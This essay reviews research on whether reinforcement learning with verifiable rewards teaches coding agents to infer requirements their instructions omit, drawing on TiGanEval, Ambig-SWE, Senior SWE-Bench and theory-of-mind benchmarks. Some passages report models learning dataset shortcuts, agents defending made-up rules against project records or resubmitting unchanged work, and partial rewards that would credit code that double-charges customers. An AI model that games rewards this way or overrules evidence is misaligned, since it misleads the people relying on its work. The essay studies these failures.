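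The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, which involves building complete systems over several hours, it rose from one success in 20 to five in 20, although the training tasks included nothing on that scale. Each of the trained model's scores comes from a single run, while the 67.4% is a published average of three runs by another organisation, Artificial Analysis. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks. The combined improvement is still too large to be due to chance.

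To find out what training had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. In one pair, the 18th of the specification's 20 requirements was that two functions should be methods of a particular object. The original model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model made them methods of that object.

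Another pair is more relevant to the retry module. The task was to write a program that solves equations in two dimensions, with no reference answers available. The original model decided that the problem was effectively one-dimensional, wrote a one-dimensional solver, and tested it on data made under the same assumption, so the tests could not reveal the mistake. The trained model started from a two-dimensional solution it could write down exactly, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program returned that solution when given that input. The check exposed an instability, which the model fixed before submitting.

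The original model's mistake resembles testing the retry module against a simulated payment provider built on the owner's false belief. A model that has learned to get independent evidence might check real payment records instead. The training included no equation solvers of this kind, so the habit seems fairly general.

Closer attention to the specification helped in the solver task because the specification was right and the model's assumption was wrong. But in the retry task, the wrong assumption is in the specification itself. Mehta and colleagues write that the trained model "treats the specification as a contract to be met in full". An agent with that habit might build and thoroughly test a module that retries every timed-out payment, and so double-charge customers more consistently than before.

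Their experiment cannot show which habit the model would follow. The training specifications included edge cases, exact interfaces and what had to stay the same, so the model had almost no practice at filling gaps in a specification. It also earned no reward for meeting a need that neither the requested checks nor the tests of existing behaviour covered. Because the researchers chose pairs in which the trained model had succeeded, the examples show what it can do but not how often it does it.

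### Training on what other people think

If training on maths and code does not give a model practice at modelling other people, perhaps RLVR can train that skill directly. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A typical test tells a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, then asks where the absent character thinks it is. This is a first-order question. A second-order question asks what one character thinks another believes, and so on. The answers are short and definite, so a program can grade them.

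Early results looked very strong. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that a model with only half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 86% on fourth-order questions in a dataset called Hi-ToM, after training on questions up to the third order. A fourth-order question is about what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev believes, which many people would struggle to follow.

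Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three datasets, including Hi-ToM. The version trained on Hi-ToM alone got 73% of first-order questions right and 94% of fourth-order ones, which is suspicious because fourth-order questions require more reasoning and should not be easier. On OpenToM, which they had kept out of training, all seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when asked to reason step by step.

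The explanation turned out to be a flaw in the stories. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) noticed that the answer to a Hi-ToM question is nearly always the object's location when one particular character left the scene. For a question about where Ann thinks Ben thinks the object is, that character is Ann. With this rule, a model can answer 99% of third- and fourth-order questions without tracking anyone else's beliefs. Zhong and colleagues audited eight popular datasets and found shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. Sarangi and Salam's result may therefore reveal more about the data than about reinforcement learning.

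Zhong and colleagues then trained models of the same size on the four datasets without known shortcuts. One story in OpenToM is about Matthew, who loves bananas and wants them within easy reach. Another character, Grant, moves them away, and the model is asked how Matthew feels about it. On questions of this type, the untrained model scored 36%. Training it to imitate correct answers raised the score to 65%, and reinforcement learning with reasoning raised it to 76%. Reinforcement learning on answers alone, without reasoning, left it at 36%.

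Some of this improvement carried over to harder questions in the same dataset. Training a model only on OpenToM's first-order questions raised its accuracy on second-order ones from 46% to 74%. When the researchers reversed the answer by changing a word or two of a story, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The imitation-trained model's accuracy fell more, from 83% to 66%, which suggests it relied more on surface patterns.

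Transfer to other datasets was much smaller. Training on OpenToM raised the model's score on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, from 67.5% to 70.4%. That is about an eighth of the gain from training on ToMATO itself, which brought the score to 90%. Zhong and colleagues also report a rise from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM, but that is one of the datasets they had found to contain shortcuts. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM still transferred better to ToMATO than imitation did, which lowered the score to 56.8%.

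A stakeholder's intentions are harder to work out than Matthew's. The story states that Matthew loves bananas, and the possible answers are positive, neutral and negative. The checkout's files don't record that the owner would rather lose a sale than annoy a regular customer, and nobody supplies a list of possible priorities to choose from. Because these experiments trained models on questions about people, they do not show whether training on maths or code improves answers to such questions. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* tested the opposite direction and found that theory-of-mind training neither raised nor lowered maths scores.

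Models can learn similar shortcuts when training tasks have unstated requirements. If the hidden requirement in every payment task is a limit on retries, a model can learn to add one every time and get full marks without examining any project.

### Current models and open-ended tasks

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by current standards. Leading models have had far more training, and researchers disagree about how well their gains carry over to tasks that a program can't grade.

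Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite their own evaluation of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some indirect support. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had too little earlier data to rule it out.

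*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results, draws on evaluations of public models. It emphasises how fast models are improving and adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

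The same METR work includes some clear failures. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations partly tests whether a model understands a stakeholder, because success depends on what METR's researchers would find useful, which no brief could fully specify. But the models may have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of research skill.

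The two views are compatible because Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, while Kinniment and colleagues are concerned with the pace of improvement. Suppose that models' success rate rises from 40% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones. Open-ended performance triples, but the gap doubles from 30 percentage points to 60.

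Neither trend shows how much verifiable rewards contributed, because leading models also learn from human preferences and a new release may have better pretraining. A widening gap could mean that RLVR transfers poorly, or that it transfers well but models improve faster on the verifiable tasks they practise directly. To separate these causes, someone has to retrain a model with one part of its training left out, which people outside the companies can't do with a leading model.

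### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A suitable experiment would start with several copies of one pretrained model and give them all the same short imitation stage, so that each can use tools and produce gradable work. The copies would then differ in their reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computing for each copy that receives any:

- **No reinforcement learning.** This copy shows what the model could do already.
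- **RLVR on fully specified maths and code.** Every tested requirement appears in the instructions, so any improvement on unstated requirements has to be transfer.
- **A reward for form only.** This copy gets the same prompts but earns its reward for finishing in the right format, whether or not the work is correct. It shows how much of the gain comes from learning to behave like an assistant.
- **RLVR with discoverable requirements.** The hidden tests also cover needs that the agent could find in the project. If even this copy does not improve at finding them, the tests are probably too insensitive to show transfer.

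The researchers would then test every copy on each of the four places where a missing requirement can be.

| Where the requirement is | Example of a test | What guards against a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | The instruction omits a limit on retries | Some projects have a good reason for a different rule |
| The project | The logs show what happened to timed-out payments | In a twin project, the logs show that the payments failed |
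| The stakeholder's head | The owner will not let customers wait more than ten seconds | Other owners have other limits, and some requests lack nothing |
| Nowhere yet | The owner objects to "payment pending" on seeing it | Different people react to the same draft in different ways |

The twin projects separate agents that investigate from agents that rely on recall. An agent that always guards against double charges because payment software usually should would look perceptive in the first project, but in the second, the same caution could stop it from retrying payments that really had failed. Only an agent that uses the logs would get both right consistently.

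Each task also needs a version with complete instructions, because a model that has only become better at coding will succeed more often on both versions. Let F be the success rate with complete instructions and P the rate with incomplete ones. Suppose F rises from 40% to 80% during training and P from 10% to 20%. P/F is 25% both before and after training, so the model is no better at working out what the instructions leave out, even though P has doubled. If P had risen to 60%, the ratio would be 75%, and better coding alone would be unlikely to explain the increase.

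Running the incomplete tasks again, with a warning that the request may leave something out, would help to separate ability from inclination. If the warning greatly improves a copy's results, that copy could already find the missing requirement but was not looking for it.

The experiment would need roughly 1,100 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in P from 20% to 25%, if each copy gets a separate set. Fewer may be enough if all the copies attempt the same tasks. SWE-Marathon, by comparison, has 20 tasks. Tests of standard practice and project evidence could reach the required size with automatic grading. Simulated users could stand in for owners who already have a fixed limit in mind, provided that their briefs vary enough. Preferences that form only when someone sees the work are the hardest to cover, because a simulated owner's reaction to "payment pending" shows only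 what another model predicts a person would feel. That part needs real people and would have to be much smaller.

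## Inferring unstated requirements from the project

The owner of the checkout doesn't know what its timeouts mean, but an agent can find out from the request logs. Liu and colleagues, whose paper includes this example, also introduced TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five fixed true requirements, and an agent can work out every unstated one from the project's code and records or by running experiments.

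A language model plays the project's owner, who knows only some of the requirements and may be wrong about the cause of a problem. The opening instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can edit files, replay recorded events, run experiments, question the owner, and submit its work up to four times. Hidden tests run each submission on data that isn't in the records, and the agent never sees a score. If a requirement fails, the owner notices one consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes another message.

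### A nightly check with four missing rules

In one task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly script that compares running services with their declared settings. The old script once reported that every service had changed, only because the machines had listed their settings in a different order, and the operator stopped reading its reports. Marek asks for a new script that ignores the order, keeps a morning queue of problems, and gives one compliance figure for each environment.

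The rule about comparing settings is the only one of the five requirements that Marek states. The other four are:

- A problem that lasts several nights gets one entry in the queue.
- An entry closes when the problem clears, and a new one opens if it returns, without overriding the operator's decisions.
- The compliance figure counts every declared service.
- Deleting a declaration also deletes the entries that belong to it.

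The project's files and four recorded runs contain enough evidence to work out all of these rules.

GPT-5.6-Luna's first submission met only the stated rule. After Marek complained of several open entries for the same problem, Luna replayed records it had not consulted before and changed how the script identifies an entry. This also fixed how entries close and reopen, which Marek had not mentioned. Luna made the last two fixes after two more complaints, and its fourth submission passed. Kimi-K3 worked out two of the unstated rules before it submitted anything. GPT-5.6-Sol met two of the five requirements at first and never improved. It fixed the first symptom Marek described, but Marek then found another symptom of the same broken rule, and Sol resubmitted unchanged work twice.

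### Scores with partial instructions

Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the Full condition, the instruction states all five requirements and the agent submits once. In the Partial condition, the instruction is incomplete, but the system prompt says that the owner's messages are "evidence about the project, not a specification" and tells the agent to inspect the project and run experiments. In the Literal condition, the instruction is the same incomplete one, but the system prompt forbids the agent from inferring further requirements. For each of the eight leading models they tested, the table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model met all five requirements.

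| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
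| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |

On the first submission, these models score 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the instruction is incomplete. Each model can usually do the work when the requirements are spelled out, so weak coding explains little of the drop. Liu and colleagues use the term outcome alignment for the ability to meet all the true requirements from a partial instruction, and conclude that it is "broadly missing".

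That description is fair for complete success, which leading models rarely achieve, but it understates how many individual requirements they meet without being told. GPT-5.6-Sol's first submissions in the Partial condition met 48.8% of the requirements, or about 2.4 of the five. The instructions covered an average of 0.7, so the model met at least 1.7 unstated requirements per task. By the same calculation, MiMo-v2.6-Pro met at least 2.7.

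Models may have met some of these requirements without investigating. In the Literal condition, Sol met about 1.6 of the five. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 12 of the 64 tasks in that condition, although no instruction covered more than two requirements. It must have met at least three others in each of those tasks, either through general good practice or by ignoring the order not to infer.

The Partial prompt raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 points compared with the Literal prompt, which forbids inference. Adding the same advice to an ordinary prompt, which neither forbids nor encourages inference, would probably help less, because a model's normal behaviour probably lies between its behaviour under the Literal and Partial prompts. No condition used an ordinary prompt, so the results don't show how much models normally lose by taking instructions too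 literally.

### Complaints and planning

The owner's complaints helped a great deal, but mostly with the problem just reported. After the first submission, the leading models fixed 37% to 59% of reported requirements by the next submission, but met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the owner complained about them. An agent with four submissions receives at most three complaints before its last attempt. If its first submission violates four requirements, it can succeed only by fixing something the owner has not yet mentioned, as Luna did in Marek's task.

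A complaint describes what went wrong in one case, and the agent has to work out the general rule. In a task about streaming data over a network, the owner reports that one response ended without releasing its connection. The general rule is that the program must close every response exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops partway, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent can fix and test the case the owner saw while the program still breaks the rule everywhere else. Across the leading models, 40% of reported requirements were still unmet two submissions later. The same models met 84% of these when the instruction stated the rule, so they could write the code once they knew what it had to do.

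More planning did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues gave three models a plan mode, in which the agent investigates without being able to edit anything, writes a plan, and then carries it out. Complete success stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These drops of three tasks and two tasks could be due to chance. The share of individual requirements met, a more informative measure, fell by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 points for DeepSeek. Both drops are several times the variation Liu and colleagues saw when they repeated DeepSeek's ordinary runs.

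The agents often stopped investigating too early and wrote plans that covered only some of the requirements. Under the second prompt, they then had to carry out the plan and submit once. This could make the problem worse, because agents often learn about a project by changing the code and seeing what happens. The result therefore counts against this form of plan mode, but a version that let agents revise their plans might do better.

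### Evidence the agents had but did not use

Liu and colleagues tested the obvious explanation for these failures, that agents don't look hard enough, by reading 100 failed attempts from the Partial condition and assigning each a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule and defended it against the project's own | 25 |
| A replay printed the violation, but the agent made no edit to fix it | 21 |
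| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 of the 100 failed attempts, all involve mishandling evidence about the requirements. Four small models in the sample mostly could not operate as agents, and 14 of their 18 failures were breakdowns. Of the 82 failures by the leading models, at least 83% were due to mishandled evidence.

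Only ten attempts failed mainly because the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief, which is the danger in the retry task. Even fewer failed because the agent didn't run a decisive test. In the two most common kinds of failure, the agent overruled evidence or left it unused. Rewarding agents for opening more files would do little to prevent either. Training would have to reward what the agent does after it finds a conflict between the evidence and its own idea of how the project works.

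### Violations that trigger no error

Research tasks were harder than software tasks even with complete instructions, and incomplete instructions reduced success on them by a larger proportion. The table shows the average rate of complete success across the eight leading models.

| Tasks | Full | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (40) | 89% | 23% | 61% |
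| Research (24) | 49% | 3% | 11% |

Complete success exaggerates the difference because it means meeting all five requirements at once. But software and research tasks still differ in the share of individual requirements met. After four submissions, the models had reached 87% of their Full level on software tasks and 57% on research tasks.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of violation shows up. If a script creates two entries for one problem, the agent can replay a recorded night and see both. Requirements in research tasks concern matters such as measurement ranges, experimental controls or budgets. If calibration records show that a sensor is unreliable above 60°C, an analysis that includes hotter readings still runs without an error and produces a tidy table. To avoid this, the agent has to read the records and realise that they limit which data it can use. The explanation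 is plausible, but the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, whose effects the experiment did not separate.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of a different design. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints unclear or left them out. They tested five models in each of four harnesses (the programs that let a model use tools and act as an agent). Unclear or missing constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but lowered the rate of compliance with those constraints by 73 points. Some of that fall does not measure inference, because the graders enforced restrictions that the agent may have had no way to discover. Even so, RLVR that rewarded only completion would hardly penalize these violations.

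An assistant can also violate the unstated requirements of an everyday request without causing an error. In one scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space. The user would not want to lose active projects or files without backups. The assistant can check for both, but the deletion succeeds whether or not it does. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every criterion in 48.3% of 205 such scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all 16. The figure also depends partly on how the scenarios were selected, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

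### Incomplete requests in real projects

TiGanEval's tasks are synthetic. AI agents start from a fully specified task, remove requirements from the instruction, invent an owner with a partial understanding, and leave clues in the project. One agent checks that performance differs between the complete and partial instructions. Human experts then review every task and repair any whose evidence does not point to a single required behaviour. The review makes the tasks fair, but a loss of 53 to 67 points is not an estimate of how much ordinary users lose by leaving requirements out.

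Liu and colleagues studied 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, averaging 17 user messages each. Sampling error alone means the share that opened with an incomplete instruction could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. Annotators judged 52% of the useful later requirements inferable, but that figure can include some that became inferable only during the session, through errors in the agent's own work. TiGanEval is stricter because each requirement must be discoverable before the first submission.

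*RealSWE* (2026) reports a much smaller drop in success with realistic instructions. Kim, Gwon and colleagues examined 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, and 88% contained little more than a statement of the problem or the feature wanted. When they rewrote 381 SWE-bench tasks to match, the success rate across seven models fell by an average of only 6.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 49.7% to 41.6%, while its close successor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 56 points on TiGanEval.

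This difference is probably due mainly to what each benchmark leaves out. Kim and colleagues' shortened requests still identify the right problem, whereas a TiGanEval owner may be wrong about the problem and never states more than two of the five requirements. Memory may also help models on SWE-bench, as it helped GPT-5.2, because the tasks come from well-known public projects.

Kim and colleagues also measured which omissions matter. For bug fixes, removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered success by 8 points on average. A request like "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves open whether the server should reject empty input or return an empty result. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference on average, perhaps because an agent can often reconstruct them. For new features, removing the user's reason for wanting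 them lowered success by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was clear for only one of the four models in that comparison. None of the models was among the strongest available.

### What real code changes leave unsaid

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, kept the original wording of real issues and worked backwards from the developers' solutions to find what the issues left out. Their 163 tasks average 4.5 implicit points each. In one task, a user of the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine reports that importing tab-separated files removes spaces it should keep. The issue does not mention that the fix must leave the import of comma-separated files unchanged.

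Three agent programs, each running six models, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to identify the stage at which each failed attempt first went wrong. In most combinations, the most common error was a misunderstood or missing requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all attempts. Agents usually understood the purpose and scope of a request, but they were worse at understanding the project's conventions for organising code and the exact meaning of its data.

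These percentages may overstate the role of unstated requirements. Each failure is attributed to its earliest mistake, which favours requirements over coding because an agent has to understand a task before it can write the code. An attempt that misses an unstated requirement might also have failed later anyway. The unstated requirements come from a single accepted solution, so some may be one developer's choice among several good ones. Nobody can tell how many failures complete instructions would have prevented without a version of each task that states every requirement.

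A central question for Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real code changes, is which unstated requirements are fair to test. Its instructions resemble messages between colleagues, and their median length is 31% of that in SWE-Bench Pro. In a talk Snorkel AI published in July 2026, lead researcher Henry Ehrenberg said it is fair to test the behaviour the instruction asks for, project practices that affect how the software works, and general good practice with no defensible alternative. For example, an agent should use the project's existing login system instead of creating another, and should limit the output of a request that could return 20 million items. The agent should be free to name a folder either "steps" or "stages".

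Snorkel AI also provides a guided version of each task with more information, and by July agents had solved all but about five of the 100 guided versions. So most of the tasks are possible, but the guided version is not a complete specification and can't be used to measure how much the missing information lowers agents' performance.

The benchmark reports two success rates. The basic rate requires the software to work. The "tasteful" rate also requires the code to meet a task-specific rubric, follow the project's practices, avoid bloat and compare acceptably with an expert's solution. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard in late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first, with a basic rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%. More than a third of its working solutions therefore failed on quality, which depends mostly on standards that the instruction leaves out but the surrounding code shows. Language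 models judge much of this quality, although Snorkel AI checked the thresholds against human reviewers and set them low.

### Newer models

TiGanEval's results do not include any Claude or Gemini models, or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than its predecessors at using context to fill routine gaps. On Senior SWE-Bench, the model's tasteful rate is 36.8%, compared with 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 tasks. Anthropic's Opus models show a clearer rise, from 18.1% for version 4.7 to 39.3% for 5.5. But the share of working solutions that also pass on quality improved mostly with version 4.8. That share was 69%, 56% and 64% in the three versions after 4.7, so later gains in the tasteful rate came mainly from more solutions working.

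Predicting any of these models' TiGanEval results from their Senior SWE-Bench scores would be risky, because the four models on both benchmarks rank in a very different order on each.

| Model | TiGanEval, Partial, first submission | Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.0% | 44.0% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
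| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 36.8% | 27.4% |

On the tasteful rate, the two OpenAI models move from the bottom to the top. This may be partly because Snorkel AI ran Sol at a very high reasoning effort, while Liu and colleagues used each provider's default settings. Matching an expert's standards may also be a different skill from discovering that an owner is mistaken.

### Do these results count against verifiable rewards?

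Liu and colleagues tested only finished models and, because of cost, trained none themselves, so a low TiGanEval score does not show that RLVR caused the weakness. RLVR might have made these models worse at inferring requirements, or it might have improved them from an even lower starting point.

The results suggest that an agent needs more than a general inclination to investigate. It must also recognise what the evidence implies and give up its own theory when the records contradict it. The Partial prompt already includes a warning that the owner may be wrong and an instruction to investigate, yet large losses remain. The same prompt did not stop the models from succeeding in the Full condition, so encouraging doubt need not prevent an agent from following an owner who is right.

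TiGanEval's design would suit RLVR because a program can check all five requirements even though the instruction is incomplete. With an all-or-nothing reward, though, a model with a 10.9% chance of completing each task, which was Sol's average rate, would learn nothing from about 40% of groups of eight attempts, because those groups would contain no success. On the research tasks, four of the eight leading models had no complete successes on their first submission. Credit for each requirement met would much more often produce differences between attempts that the model could learn from, but it would also reward a module that charges customers twice but meets every other requirement.

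Training on tasks from a single pipeline could also teach the model shortcuts, such as always looking for clues to exactly five rules. A convincing test would therefore use projects built by other people and include an ordinary prompt as well as TiGanEval's three conditions.

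## When coding agents ask, assume or go ahead

An agent cannot discover by investigating that the checkout owner wants customers to wait no more than ten seconds. It can ask the owner, choose a limit and state it, or go ahead with whatever number ends up in the code, perhaps without noticing there was anything to decide.

### Product features and published guidance

Coding agents give users several ways to supply information missing from a project's files. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, holds standing rules that the agent reads at the start of a session. The owner could write the ten-second limit there, but only after realising that an agent would need it. A plan mode lets the user correct the agent's plan before any code changes. Amazon's Kiro extends this to written documents for requirements, design and tasks. Some agents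 also have a question tool, which lets them ask the user a question mid-task and continue with the answer. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for Codex users, applies research on clarification to plan mode, AGENTS.md and approval modes, which set what the agent may do without confirmation.

A plan is most useful for requirements that people recognise more easily than they recall. The owner will probably object if the plan says "retry for up to 30 seconds", but has nothing to react to if the plan never mentions a time limit. The plan-mode test in TiGanEval measured whether planning improves an agent's own investigation, not whether a plan helps people recognise requirements.

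The developers' guidance for their models treats asking as one option among several. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec generally favour making a safe guess and stating the assumptions, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear to attempt. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For long autonomous tasks, it advises looking for ways to avoid delays from waiting for a person, such as making choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most worthwhile just before a destructive action. All of this advice depends on the model detecting that it is making an assumption.

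### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, split handling an incomplete request into noticing the gap, asking about it and using the answer. They treated the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as complete and had GPT-4o shorten each one. To test noticing, they randomly gave an agent either the original or the shortened issue, and varied how strongly they encouraged it to ask questions. A perfect agent would ask only about the shortened issues, while one that always or never asked would be right half the time.

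| Model | Accuracy when told it may ask | Accuracy when told asking is critical | Shortened issues it missed (asking critical) | Complete issues it queried (asking critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
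| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging models to ask questions often changed how much they asked without making them better at choosing when to ask. Llama asked about almost everything, while Qwen asked no questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, and it is also the strongest evidence that the skill improves between generations, since all six models date from 2024 or 2025. The test counts only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that reads the code first and asks later gets no credit. However, the shortened issues were missing more detail than naturally incomplete ones usually are, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

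Smaller omissions are harder to spot. For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators deleted one to three facts from each of 419 programming puzzles. One puzzle asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The puzzles lacked an average of 1.65 facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per puzzle and GPT-5 only 0.70. When two facts were missing, the best model asked about both in 8% of cases. Three of the models asked about a missing unit two-thirds of the time, but no model asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break ties, more than an eighth of the time. A missing comparison rule is easier to overlook than a missing unit because an instruction to sort by score seems complete until two scores are equal.

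Longer reasoning did not help with this. When Fang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before replying, its success rate rose from 48.8% to 50.0% on complete puzzles but fell from 38.2% to 34.3% on incomplete ones. The model also asked slightly fewer questions. Not asking may sometimes be justified, because the puzzles are public and a model could have memorized the deleted fact.

Newer models still ask too little. In October 2026, the same group published *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing questions. As a baseline, they let GPT-5.5 decide when to ask. Its questions were about a missing fact 59% of the time, but they covered only 15% of the missing facts.

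The method first generates many candidate questions, then discards those that are irrelevant or that the instruction already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and has the model write three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer agree on an output and most programs for the other agree on a different output. For the checkout, "Does a payment the bank declined count as failed?" would pass because the two answers lead to different retries. A question about an internal variable's name would be dropped because the answer wouldn't change the output.

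With this method, GPT-5.5 asked about 37% of the missing facts, and half of its questions were useful. That is a large gain, but the model still missed most of the facts. The method also needs a task small enough to program six times per question, and an input that reveals the difference. It would have trouble with an owner's objection to the words "payment pending".

### Asking well and using the answer

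Models score much better when the test requires them to ask questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) scored models' questions about 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing technical premises in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of a scripted conversation. A model that can find nearly all the missing premises by asking, but seldom asks when given the choice, fails more because it doesn't ask than because it can't ask useful questions.

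ClarEval also measures how many turns agents take to clarify a premise. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.49 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.40. The average includes only the premises that an agent did clarify, so an agent that asked one easy question and overlooked four hard ones would get a perfect score of 1.

Good questions also depend on what the agent does beforehand. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and asked six, but got only slightly more information. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would be unlikely to know.

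Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much answers help by requiring models to ask questions and having GPT-4o answer them from the full issue. Every model did better on the shortened issues than it had without asking. The largest relative improvement was 74%, which would take a model from solving 20% of the issues to about 35%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, could also name the files that needed changing, which many real users could not do.

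Coding agents sometimes fail to use the answers they get. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes learned from the user which files to change and then searched the codebase for them anyway. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar problem on a larger scale, when agents built whole projects from vague product requests. Letting the agents question a simulated user closed only part of the gap between vague and complete requests. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not reliably pass more tests, because they often failed to build what they had learned into the finished project.

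*Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes one remedy, a system that assigns detecting missing information and writing code to separate agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete task descriptions, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Both set-ups used the same model, so the single agent did not use all of that model's ability.

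This approach may not help with every kind of task. When Fang and colleagues tried it on their puzzles with GPT-5.5, the share of missing facts the model asked about rose only from 15% to 20%, while the share of its questions that were useful fell from 59% to 34%. The puzzles contain no code to explore, so a separate detector may have little information to use.

### Requirements that arrive in pieces

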